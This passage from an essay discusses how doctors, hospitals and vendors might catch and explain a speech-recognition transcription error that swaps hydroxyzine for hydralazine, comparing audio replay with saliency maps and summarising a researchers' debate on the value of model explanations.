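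If the doctor replays those few seconds, they hear "hydroxyzine" and can correct the note. This works whether the recogniser or the language model made the mistake. If the language model changed a correct transcript, a saliency map of the recogniser would show nothing wrong. If the recogniser invented a drug name during a pause, the doctor would hear on replay that no drug was named, whereas the map might be diffuse or highlight background noise.

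Replay has weaknesses too. The recording has to exist and be clear enough to understand, and the doctor needs a reason to play it. A doctor who has just read "hydralazine" may also hear that word because they expect it. Software could prompt doctors to listen more often by presenting every drug name and dose with its audio, whatever the confidence score. Playing three seconds of audio for each of five drugs would take 15 seconds. These clips wouldn't reveal a drug that the note left out, but comparing the note with the prescription might.

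After the correction, the hospital will want to know whether other notes contain the same error. It could search for notes that list hydralazine for patients without high blood pressure, then replay the recordings. The vendor has to decide on a repair, and an explanation might save time by showing whether the encoder confused the sounds or the decoder favoured the more common name. The vendor could also add "hydroxyzine" to the hotword list and measure whether the error disappears.

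### Where the sides disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the two groups of researchers have different users in mind. Ghassemi and colleagues object to relying on explanations in decisions about individual patients, while Glazer and colleagues hope to help developers repair models. Both groups could accept a vendor using activation patching to look for a fault while its customers see only audio, transcripts and error rates.

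Madsen and colleagues would still disagree with Ghassemi and colleagues about what to do when tests are incomplete and nobody has shown that the explanations are reliable. Madsen and colleagues would add explanations, because tests alone will miss some failures. Ghassemi and colleagues would do more validation instead, because a misleading explanation can cause errors of its own. An experiment could settle part of this disagreement by having medical typists correct transcripts with known errors, using audio replay alone, replay with saliency maps, or replay with random highlights. If the maps led to no more corrections than the random highlights in the same time, they would have no value for this task, even if they were faithful to the model.

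Experiments can't settle whether people are owed a reason when a transcript harms them. A patient given the wrong drug because of a transcription error may need only the right drug and a corrected record, and the audio is enough to determine what both should be. A suspect whose words the software wrongly transcribed as an admission may also want to know why the error happened, even after a court has thrown out the transcript. If the suspect is entitled to an answer, that is a reason to want explanations regardless of how many errors they prevent.
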